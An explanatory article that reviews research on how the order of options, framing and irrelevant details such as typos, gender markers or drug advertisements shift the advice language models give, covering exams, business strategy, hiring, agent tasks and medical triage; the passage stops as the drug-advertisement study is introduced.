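# How option order and irrelevant details change the advice language models give

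## What it means for advice to depend on order or irrelevant detail

Many people ask large language models for advice by describing a decision, listing the options and asking which one to take. The *recommendation* is the course of action the model advises, as distinct from the wording or reasons around it. Ideally it depends only on the facts of the case and what the person wants, but it can also depend on the order in which the question lists the options, or on a detail that gives no reason to prefer any of them.

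In a small example from *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model of the time, a question from an imaginary parent about which of two children was smarter. The son builds impressive Lego castles from the instructions, and the daughter designs Lego gardens to go with them. This is a *forced choice*, a question that requires the model to pick one of the listed options. On January 29, 2025, the researchers sent two versions at the same moment, one listing the son first and the other listing the daughter first. They used the ChatGPT website while logged out, so that no earlier conversation could influence the result. Both times, the model picked the child listed first.

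Two requests are weak evidence of an order effect. The parent's description gives almost no basis for either answer, and a model that chose at random would give different answers to the two versions half the time, whatever the order. It would pick the first-listed child in both versions a quarter of the time. The example therefore illustrates an order effect but doesn't establish one. It also shows how easily one can misread a single answer. Someone who saw only the first exchange might have diagnosed a bias in favour of boys, as Guan and colleagues point out, and someone who saw only the second might have diagnosed a bias in favour of girls.

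### From question to recommendation

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it to behave as an assistant, partly using human rankings of its answers. To answer a question, the model computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

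*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, a reference entry updated in October 2026, describes the mechanics: the software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose the whole recommendation comes down to one token, A or B, with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ and temperature $T$. Then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)/T}}$$

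If A's score is 0.4 higher, the model picks A 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and 98% of the time at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

Suppose the content of the question favours A by 0.1, and being listed first adds 0.3 to an option's score. (These numbers are invented, and the effects in a real model may not simply add.) With A first, A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, which gives A a probability of 60% at temperature 1. With B first, A's score is 0.2 lower than B's, and its probability falls to 45%. That is a modest change at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the model always recommends whichever option is listed first.

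If the content had favoured A by 3 instead of 0.1, the same pull from the first position would have moved A's probability only from 96% to 94%, and the recommendation at temperature 0 would not have changed. In this toy model, the recommendation at temperature 0 reverses only if the pull from position is larger than the preference from content. Reversals are therefore most likely in a *near tie*, where the model has little or no preference between the options. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, which reports experiments with GPT-4 and other early models, makes a similar conjecture, that sensitivity to order arises when uncertainty among the top choices combines with a bias toward certain positions.

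Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's output mostly, but not entirely, repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happens because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then gives slightly different scores, which can change which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks. The difference is harmless in this example, but the same process can change a model's advice from "accept the offer" to "decline it".

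Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't remove the effect of option order, because reordering changes the scores a model gives the options, and temperature only affects how the model picks from those scores. Rewording can still change the answer too. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which models at temperature 0 gave different answers to questions with the same meaning. According to Pozo Ramos, Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone testing those models can't turn off random sampling.

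Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers can adjust how much that model reasons but cannot switch the reasoning off. A model generates its reasoning token by token, and each token affects the ones that follow. By the time the model reaches its answer, the reasoning may have made one option nearly certain, even if the model had no strong preference at the start. A small change early on, such as a sentence about salary instead of commuting time, might have led to an equally confident argument for the other option. The person asking may have no way to notice this, because Opus 5.5 omits the text of its reasoning blocks by default.

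The process is the same for *free-text advice*, which the model gives in its own words instead of choosing from a list. The recommendation is harder to score because it can depend on any of several hundred tokens rather than on one letter.

### Four sources of change

When two answers differ, the difference can come from four places, and a tester who lumps them together will blame the wrong one.

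- *Repeat variation* is the difference between answers when exactly the same text goes in several times. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a study of commercial recommendations, sent each of six prompts six times, and for four of the six the top recommendation changed between identical runs.
- *Option order* is the sequence in which the question lists the alternatives, as with the son and the daughter.
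- *Framing* describes the same facts in different terms: a treatment with a 60% chance of success, or one with a 40% chance of failure. Switching between gain and loss wording in this way changed some recommendations from all seven models in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026).
- *Added detail* puts something new into the question. In one test from *Value Leakage* (2026), a user weighing an interesting current job against a better-paid offer asks a model for relevant research, and some versions name the model's own maker as one of the employers.

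Repeat variation should be measured first because it is present in every comparison of the other three. In the invented near tie at temperature 1, two requests with the options in opposite orders would disagree 51% of the time, while two requests with identical text, A first in both, would disagree 48% of the time. One request per order cannot distinguish an order effect from repeat variation, which is the weakness of the Lego example.

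Repeating the same request enough times makes it possible to separate the effect of order from variation between repeats. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) measured how far a system called Jev shifted its probabilities when the same request was repeated and when the options were reordered, on three sets of classification questions. On each set, repetition moved the probabilities about a quarter as far as reordering did. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model than GPT-4o mini, answered 12% to 19% of pairs differently when their order changed. The model ran at its default sampling setting, so an unknown share of those changes may be variation between repeats rather than an effect of order.

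Added detail also differs from order and framing because it changes the information in the question. Swapping two options adds no information, so no argument is needed to show that the swap is irrelevant. Calling a new fact an *irrelevant detail* requires an argument that it gives no good reason to change the recommendation. An employer's name may be irrelevant if the user only wants general research on job satisfaction, but it could matter a good deal if the user wants to know whether to take the job.

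### Equivalent versions and the two errors

Two wordings of a question are *equivalent versions* if they give the same reasons for and against each option, and so should get the same advice. The two Lego questions are equivalent, and so are the two descriptions of the treatment. A *flip* is a change of recommendation between two equivalent versions.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, put the idea formally. They treat a decision $d$ as two alternatives together with a context, and write $Q(d)$ for the set of all statements that express that decision. If $q$ and $q'$ both belong to $Q(d)$, and $r_m(q)$ is what model $m$ recommends in reply to $q$, then a violation occurs whenever

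$$r_m(q') \neq r_m(q)$$

Two answers are equivalent if they give the same advice, even if their wording differs. One test replaces a question about which of two options is better with a question about which is worse. A model that consistently favours laptops over tablets should answer "laptop" to the first and "tablet" to the second. If it gives the same word both times, its advice has flipped.

Vardi and Sedoc distinguish rewordings that leave the decision unchanged from changes that narrow or shift it. Their example is whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students. Asking about engineering students narrows the question, and a model might sensibly recommend a tablet for students in general and a laptop for engineers. Vardi and Sedoc treat that reversal as a condition on the original advice, which still holds, but not for everyone it seemed to cover. If the advice reverses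 when only the order of the options changes, that counts against it altogether.

An adviser can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can change its advice when nothing relevant has changed, which counts as a flip. It can also keep its advice when something relevant has changed, as when a student explains that the course software runs only on a laptop and the model still recommends the tablet. A program that recommended tablets to everybody would be useless as an adviser, but it would never flip. It would also pass the better-or-worse test, which catches a program that always outputs the same word but not one that always gives the same advice. To catch it, a tester needs some pairs of questions that call for different recommendations.

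Flips cluster in near ties, where the model scores the options almost equally. Sometimes either option will do, and the flip is harmless. But the options may be far from equal for the person who has to live with one of them, and the model may be bad at telling them apart. Users also can't rely on the model's stated confidence to spot the problem because, as Vardi and Sedoc note, a model can express high confidence in a recommendation and still reverse it when the question is reworded.

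### How a high score can hide the first error

Most tests of language models report the share of questions answered correctly, usually with each question's options in a single order. Such a test cannot detect answers that flip when the order changes, because the model answers each question only once. Repeating the test in a second order and comparing the scores can still miss flips, because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly in the first order. In the second order, it gets 12 of those wrong and 12 others right. Its score is still 84, but 24 answers have changed.

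In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and rotated the options through every starting position. Claude Haiku 4.5, at temperature 0, scored 84%, but on 23% of the questions it did not keep the same answer through all the rotations. This share is called the *flip rate* here. GPT-4.1 mini scored 82% and had a flip rate of 20%.

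Hanna and Feng also checked whether each model's accuracy depended on the position of the correct answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point across positions, which suggests almost no overall *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. However, effects that run in opposite directions on different questions can cancel out in an average. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem about its own measurements and handles it by looking at each question separately.

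Guan and colleagues' larger experiments have the same difficulty. On 14,042 MMLU questions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on a measure that combines precision and recall, both with the options in their original order and with the options shuffled. They correctly report no significant change in performance, but the two scores don't show how many individual answers changed.

Averages also hide variation between repeated runs of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a consistency measure that captures this variation. They run each task several times, take the success rate $\hat{p}$ for that task, compute $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, and average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consider two systems that both succeed 80% of the time overall. If the first always completes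 the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, its consistency is 1. If the second has an 80% chance on every task, its consistency is 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first system, but can't do this with the second because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

Their measure for rewording is weaker. It divides accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1, so a system that gained as many correct answers as it lost would get a perfect score, as in the 84-out-of-100 example. Counting flips question by question avoids this problem. It also works without an answer key, which most decisions people want advice on don't have.

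## How far the order of options changes the recommendation

In 2023, two groups of researchers reordered the answers in multiple-choice exams and found that language models' scores changed. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka of Megagon Labs proposed the near-tie explanation described earlier. Chujie Zheng and colleagues attributed much of the effect to the option labels, because models favored certain letters, such as A, whichever answer the letter marked. Moving an option down an ordinary lettered list changes its letter as well as its position.

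Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia of Columbia Business School later varied order and labels separately in *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025). They asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 which of two sets of countries was more like a third set. Over 5,447 prompts, the models chose the first-listed set 63% of the time. The labels had a larger effect, with the models choosing the set labelled B over the one labelled C 74% of the time.

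If models pick the first-listed set 63% of the time on average, and each comparison runs equally often in both orders, then at least 26% of the comparisons flip. When a model picks the same set in both orders, that set is listed first once and second once, so the average stays at 50%. To reach 63%, flips toward the first-listed set must outnumber flips toward the second-listed set by 26 percentage points.

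### Business strategy

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, published in *Harvard Business Review* in March, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) describe a test much closer to giving advice than comparing sets of countries is. They asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two options on each of seven questions. The models had to say whether a company should stand out from its rivals or compete on price, use technology to replace its workers or to help them, aim for this quarter's earnings or for the long term, focus on new markets or existing ones, keep control central or local, compete or collaborate, and pursue radical or incremental innovation. Each model answered each question 50 times. On most questions the models tended to choose the same side, and they nearly always advised companies to stand out, help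 the workers and think long-term.

The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5 alone. They reversed the two options, told the model that it was the manager, required it to list pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. On five of the seven questions, these changes generally raised or lowered the share of answers that matched the model's usual choice by 22%. Most of that shift came from reversing the options, which cut the share by 19%.

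The article doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If GPT-5 initially recommended the long term in 90% of runs, a fall of 19 points would leave 71% and a relative fall of 19% would leave 73%. If it started at 60%, the results would differ more, at 41% and 49%. Either way, 19% is a net figure, and some answers may have flipped in the opposite direction.

On the other two questions (whether to stand out or compete on price, and whether to help workers or replace them), no change to the prompt moved the answers by as much as 2%. This would be expected if the model's preference on those questions was much stronger than the effect of option order. The consistency doesn't make the advice good. Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco built huge businesses on low prices, a strategy the models tended to dismiss for everyone.

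A second set of more than 15,000 trials added context by presenting the company as a bank, a tech startup, a construction firm or a nonprofit, in anything from a single phrase to a detailed description. This moved the share of usual answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. So reversing two options apparently changed GPT-5's advice more than explaining what kind of company wanted it. The comparison is rough, because the 19% is a shift in one direction, apparently on the five questions that moved at all, while the 11% averages rises and falls. Ideally, the company's industry would matter more than the order of the options, because only the industry can be a good reason for or against competing on price.

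Romasanta and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias "may itself be random". That seems too strong, since they also report that the model's leanings persisted however they worded the prompt. Their result also comes from forced choices. When they let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended doing both. Order could still affect which option gets more weight in a mixed strategy, but counting either-or answers can't show that.

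### Longer lists and longer tasks

Someone choosing a health plan or a piece of software may paste in thirty options instead of two. The most detailed measurements of the effects of long lists come from *decision models*, which are language models adapted to choose instead of write. A decision model reads a question and a list of options once and returns a probability for each option. Because it writes no answer or reasoning, it is fast and cheap to run. Companies use decision models inside larger systems to route documents, handle customer requests or pick an AI agent's next tool, often with nobody checking the choice. TypeSafe AI's Jev is one example, and OpenAI offers another through its Decisions API.

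Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested these two models and eight open ones in November 2026. They ran each question in as many orders as it had options, so that every option took every position exactly once. They then divided the share of questions each model got right in every order by its average accuracy. On CLINC150, where the model has to identify what a user wants from a digital assistant, OpenAI's model scored 97.8% on this measure with 4 options. With all 151 options it scored 44.2%, because it was right 85.6% of the time on average but right in every order on only 37.8% of the requests. On a similar collection, Intern-Decision 4B, a small open model, fell from 96.8% with 4 options to 7.5% with 60.

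The requests stayed the same as the lists grew, and each longer list contained the shorter ones, so the added options must account for the fall. But a model that has to be right in all 151 orders has many more chances to make an error than one that has to be right in all 4. If errors were independent and equally likely in every order, a rate that keeps 97.8% of the model's accuracy over 4 orders would keep only about 33% over 151, which is lower than the 44.2% that Liu and colleagues measured. This calculation is crude because real errors cluster on the same questions, but it shows that the reported fall could occur without the model becoming any more sensitive to order.

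The chance that a model gives different answers in two orders ("flips") is a fairer measure, because it doesn't automatically rise with the number of orders. The table compares flips with "kept" for three of the models, on school science questions (ARC), a harder exam (MMLU-Pro) and CLINC150. "Kept" is the share of average accuracy that remains when the model must be right in every order.

| Test | Options | OpenAI: kept | OpenAI: flips | Jev: kept | Jev: flips | Mammoth 27B: kept | Mammoth 27B: flips |
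|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 97.4% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | 62.5% | 37.9% | 85.9% | 9.6% | 86.5% | 11.4% |
| CLINC150 | 151 | 44.2% | 13.5% | 80.9% | 5.4% | 97.3% | 1.1% |

All three models changed their answers most often on the hard exam, and less often on a list fifteen times as long. The long list barely affected Mammoth, the largest open model in the test. Difficulty seems to matter at least as much as length. Size helps, but not dependably. On MMLU-Pro, Mammoth lost only about 3 points less than d3-nano, which is less than a tenth as large.

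A test that always compares just two orders avoids the problem of extra chances. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, had Llama 3.3 70B rank films or books for a user, once from a shuffled list and once from the same list in reverse. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. If the two rankings put $n_c$ pairs of items in the same order and $n_d$ pairs in opposite orders, then for $n$ items

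$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For films, it fell from 0.67 with 10 items to 0.47 with 30, so the share of pairs that swapped places rose from about 17% to about 27%. For books, it fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Some of this disagreement arises because rankings vary between runs even when the order of the list stays the same. With 10 films, tau between repeated runs was 0.90 when the order was fixed and 0.63 when the researchers reversed the list, so most of the disagreement at that length comes from order. With 30 films, the variation between runs could also be larger.

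In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 640 options, only one of which was correct. In one task, the model had to find the passage that helped answer a question. When the number of passages rose from 5 to 160, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B. In a medical task, the much stronger GPT-5.4 picked the right diagnosis 98.5% of the time from 5 candidates, 77.5% from 160, and 49.0% from 640.

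Accuracy can fall on a longer list simply because the question is harder, so Lin and colleagues also looked at where in the list the models' choices fell. They had spread the correct answers evenly, so a perfect model would take a fifth of its choices from each fifth of the list. With 160 diagnoses, Llama 3.1 8B took 81% of its choices from the first fifth and 1% from the last. Qwen3-30B took 46% from the first fifth and 9% from the last. The pattern remained when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so a preference for low numbers alone doesn't explain it. Llama 3.1 8B also found the correct answer less and less often as they moved it down a fixed list of wrong ones. They report only accuracy for GPT-5.4, so it's unclear how much of its decline comes from position.

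When an agent makes a series of choices, the order of options can affect it at every step. Liu and colleagues tested this on 190 web tasks of at least five steps, where each step offers ten page elements to act on. Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth, when eight of the ten models kept less than half. By the tenth step, nine of the ten models were more likely than not to take a different path when the order changed, and the most robust model had a 46.6% chance of doing so. Accumulation over many steps explains most of this. Mammoth had about a 5% chance of changing its choice at a single step, which gives a 40% chance of at least one change over ten independent steps.

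The test supplied the correct earlier actions at each step, whatever the model had chosen. A live agent gets no such help. One changed click leaves it on a different page, from which it may recover or wander further off. (The same paper compares eight remedies, some of which remove the sensitivity to order completely.)

### Do only near ties flip?

Flips can do harm even if they happen only when the model rates the options almost equally, because one option may still be much better for the person asking. An exam question, for example, has one right answer even when the model barely favors one option over another.

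Long lists add to the problem. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the gap between a model's scores for the correct answer and the best wrong one shrank as the list grew. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini eventually scored a wrong answer higher than the correct one.

Without an answer key, it is harder to show that changing the order made a recommendation worse. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) therefore use the model's own choices as the standard. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to pick the stronger of two job candidates from their résumés, and the better of two paint colours for a child's room. Unlike candidates, colours have no gender or personal name that could complicate the result.

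GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés at four levels of quality for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents. The models themselves proposed the colours, from robin's egg blue down to black. Yin and colleagues checked that each level beat the next one down. They then chose pairs within each level in which neither option had won consistently, and ran every pair in both orders. The table shows the share of choices that went to the first-listed option at temperature 1. Since each option came first half the time, a model that ignored order would score 50% in every cell.

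| Quality | GPT-4o-mini, colours | Claude 3 Haiku, colours | Llama 3 8B, colours | GPT-4o-mini, résumés | Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | Llama 3 8B, résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 98% | 73% | 72% | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Second | 89% | 15% | 86% | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Third | 31% | 20% | 60% | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Lowest | 21% | 15% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Option order has a large effect, and its direction depends on how good the options are. All three models favoured the first of two excellent options and the second of two poor ones, although they switched at different levels of quality. With weak résumés, all three picked the second candidate almost every time. A recruiter who had heard that language models favour the first candidate and tried to correct for it would make the bias worse for most of these résumés.

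With three options, models sometimes favoured the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle of three plain colours every time, and it also favoured the middle résumé at three of the four levels. Llama 3 8B, however, never chose the middle option among the second-best colours at temperature 0, and split its choices evenly between the first and the last.

To find out whether order merely breaks ties or overrides a preference, Yin and colleagues compare a model's behaviour at two temperatures. Let $P_T(a)$ be the share of answers that go to option $a$ at temperature $T$ when both orders come up equally often. At temperature 0 there are, near enough, two possibilities. Either the model picks the same option in both orders, so that $P_0(a)$ is close to 1 or 0, or it picks the same place in both orders, so that each option wins once and $P_0(a)$ is close to 0.5. Temperature 1 adds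 enough chance to reveal a leaning that the position effect had covered up. This gives three kinds of preference:

- *Robust*: $P_0(a) \approx 1$ and $P_1(a) > 0.5$. The model prefers $a$, and order doesn't change that.
- *Fragile*: $P_0(a) \approx 0.5$ and $P_1(a) > 0.5$. The model prefers $a$, but at temperature 0 the order decides.
- *Indifferent*: $P_0(a) \approx 0.5$ and $P_1(a) = 0.5$. There is no preference to override.

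They illustrate the fragile case with invented numbers. Suppose the model values option $a$ at 5 and option $b$ at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature 0 the first-listed option always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 if it is $a$ and by 5.3 to 5 if it is $b$. To an observer, the model would seem indifferent between the two options and inclined to pick whichever comes first.

Now let temperature 1 add a random amount $\varepsilon$ to the first option, anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 with equal likelihood. With $a$ first, $a$ wins if $5.2 + \varepsilon$ is at least 5.1. With $b$ first, $b$ wins if $5.3 + \varepsilon$ is at least 5. The range of $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 wide, so

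$$P(a \text{ wins when first}) = P(\varepsilon \geq -0.1) = \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.625$$

$$P(b \text{ wins when first}) = P(\varepsilon \geq -0.3) = \frac{0.7}{0.8} = 0.875$$

The model chooses each option more often when it is listed first, but it chooses $b$ more often overall. When $a$ is first, $b$ still wins 37.5% of the time, and when $b$ is first, it wins 87.5%, so over both orders $b$ takes $(0.375 + 0.875)/2$, or 62.5%, of the choices. At temperature 0, anyone who listed $a$ first would have got $a$, the option the model chose less often overall.

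Yin and colleagues then ran 600 comparisons for each of 24 pairs at temperature 1. They found a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 colour pairs and 5 of the 12 résumé pairs. Chance alone would produce about one across all 24. The strongest preference between résumés was Llama 3 8B's, at 66% to 34%. Among the colours, Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time. But at temperature 0 it almost always chose the second of two plain colours, so it would have told a parent who listed Pale Linen first to paint the room Oyster.

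So order can do more than break exact ties. But most of the hidden preferences were slight, with splits such as 56% to 44%, which still count as near ties in the sense used here. Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that the models found hard to separate, so their results can't show how often order overturns a clear preference. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because flips may well be concentrated in near ties, even though one option in a near tie can still be better than the other.

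The 62.5% in the example and the 64% for Pale Linen may not measure preference alone. If being listed first adds the same bonus to every option, the option with the higher underlying value always gets more than half of the choices over both orders. But if one colour gains more from going first than the other does, the average mixes the model's preference with the position effect, and calling it the model's true preference is a choice of definition. "Inferior" here means only that the model chose the option less often, and nobody asked whether the parent would have liked Oyster better.

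The three models were also small, already dated in 2025, and had to reply with only a name or colour. Yin and colleagues repeated the colour test on Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, and saw the same reversal. It chose the first colour 91% of the time at the highest level, then 16%, 4% and 2% as the level fell. They report no test of that model on résumés. Nobody can now run the full procedure on Anthropic's latest models, because they don't accept a temperature of 0.

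### Hiring

In Yin and colleagues' résumé comparisons, all three models favoured women overall, but by much less than they favoured a position in the list. When a man was paired with a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% when both candidates were the same gender. Among second-level résumés, where GPT-4o-mini leaned toward the second candidate, a woman listed first still won 40.6% of the time, while a man listed first won 6.2%. An audit that always listed men and women in the same order could therefore badly misjudge the gap between them.

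*Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit of hiring systems, used pairs that were closer to a recruiter's usual problem, because one résumé in each pair was stronger. All four models picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first, so the weaker résumé usually won when it came second. An employer would not have considered these pairs ties, although the models may have scored the two résumés closely.

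Other studies found that models favored the first option. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (April 2026) found that the small model ChatGLM3-6B matched résumés to jobs well when the right résumé came first, but that its performance depended heavily on that position. A fine-tuned model in the same study showed a similar preference, but after shuffling the labels, the researchers concluded that much of it was for the letter A. The same confusion of position and letter complicated the exam studies of 2023, and a hiring team could easily repeat it by calling its applicants Candidate A and Candidate B.

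Columbia Business School warns recruiters in a press release that ChatGPT may prefer Candidate A just because that candidate comes first. The experiments behind the warning didn't involve job candidates, and studies that did use résumés have found preferences for both earlier and later candidates. The direction can depend on the model, the labels and the quality of the applicants, so an employer can't assume that another study's result applies to its own hiring. *Can AI Judge You?* recommends small pilot studies on the employer's own job profiles, which seems right, provided the employer tests each pair of résumés in both orders.

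### Newer models

Many of the models above are small or out of date, and larger ones do better on at least some tests. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026) found pronounced position bias across five languages in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and much less in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost none when it reasoned before answering, although Liu and colleagues cite other work in which longer reasoning did not help.

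Other recent results are less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose changes in answers were described earlier, is newer than any of those three models. OpenAI's decision model, tested in November 2026, changed its answer between two orders of the same options 16% of the time on average over seven tests.

The difference may lie partly in the questions. The October study used multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents. As models improve, they become more confident in their answers to such questions, so position is less likely to change the result. Advice on a job offer or a business strategy may stay close to a tie however capable the model becomes, because the reasons on each side are balanced or because the user has left out the facts that would settle it. Within a single study, GPT-5 kept its recommendation on two strategy questions and changed it on five others. A low flip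 rate on an exam is therefore weak evidence that the same model will give steady advice.

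## How far irrelevant details change the recommendation

Early evidence that irrelevant details can mislead language models came from school arithmetic. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to word problems and found that accuracy fell dramatically. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted clauses that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, a problem about selling eggs might mention that three of the eggs are small. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, cite drops in accuracy of up to 65% from that test.

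Some later models handle irrelevant details better, though not in every test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on variations of 100 such problems. Adding irrelevant context reduced GPT-4o mini to less than 80% of its usual accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had no trouble. But in *BanglaMATH* (2025), irrelevant details in Bangla school problems often led Gemini 2.5 Flash to a wrong answer.

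### Patient messages

The most detailed test of irrelevant details in advice uses messages from patients. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on the patient's sex. They altered each message in nine ways meant to imitate how real patients write. For example, extra spaces and typos represented patients with limited English or little experience with computers, and uncertain language represented patients with health anxiety.

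GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med 20B, a model built for medicine, each generated three free-text answers to every message at temperature 0.7. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer recommended that the patient manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a resource such as a lab test.

A model's answer can vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers ran the unaltered messages again and subtracted the changes between those runs. The table shows the remaining changes in answers about whether to manage at home, in percentage points averaged over the four models. The last column counts only cases where a clinician's answer was available, so it can be higher than the column before it.

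| Alteration | Any change in the advice | Change to managing at home | Change to managing at home when clinicians advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
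| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

All of these figures are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos. Colourful language had the largest effect, but that result is the hardest to interpret. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages for the two language changes and the two gender changes, and its colourful versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. The researchers checked the rewriting by hand, but a more dramatic message could still suggest a more serious illness. They used fixed rules for the other five alterations. Putting a message into capitals, which can't add a symptom, still changed the advice in an extra 5.4% of cases.

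Changes towards managing at home rose by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 points where clinicians had advised against it. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstates this shift as a 7% to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home. That range covers changes in both directions, and averages 7.3 points in the paper's summary. If the 7.3 and the 4.6 are both shares of all cases, nearly 3 points of the extra changes were towards more care, and the net shift towards self-care was under 2 points.

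The direction is clearer for advice on whether to see a clinician. Changes that dropped a recommended visit rose by 3.8 points, while changes of all kinds rose by 2.8 points, so on the same assumption, changes that added a visit must have become rarer. Gourabathina argues that the direction matters because failing to send a patient who needs care is much more harmful than sending one who doesn't.

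Women did worse than men after most of the alterations. The models' recommendations about a clinic visit changed more often for women, and the models more often stopped recommending a visit that clinicians considered necessary. Advice about managing at home sometimes varied more for men, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues report a gap in errors of about 7% after they added white space. MIT News reports the same 7% as if it applied to the whole study.

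When the researchers removed gender markers from the messages and asked each model to infer the patient's gender, they found similar gaps between the patients it classified as women and those it classified as men. A clinic that deleted "female, 55" from its messages could therefore still get different advice for women.

A second experiment measured diagnoses instead of recommendations. It used 1,333 cases, mostly from medical licensing exam questions, and had AI agents play the patients in some versions. The seven alterations that suited these cases lowered accuracy by about 7% on average. Accuracy fell by 7.5% when the models read the case and by 7.6% in a conversation of several turns, so conversation added almost nothing, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that it makes the problem worse. The larger effect in this experiment probably comes from the task or the cases.

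GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the two Llama models from 2024, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current models. The researchers also say that they set out to show that answers change, and not that any particular alteration will reliably push them one way. (In follow-up work, according to MIT News, the same alterations did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.)

### Drug advertisements

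Unlike typos, drug advertisements promote a particular treatment. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested their effect in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave twelve models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. The team analysed 258,559 answers.

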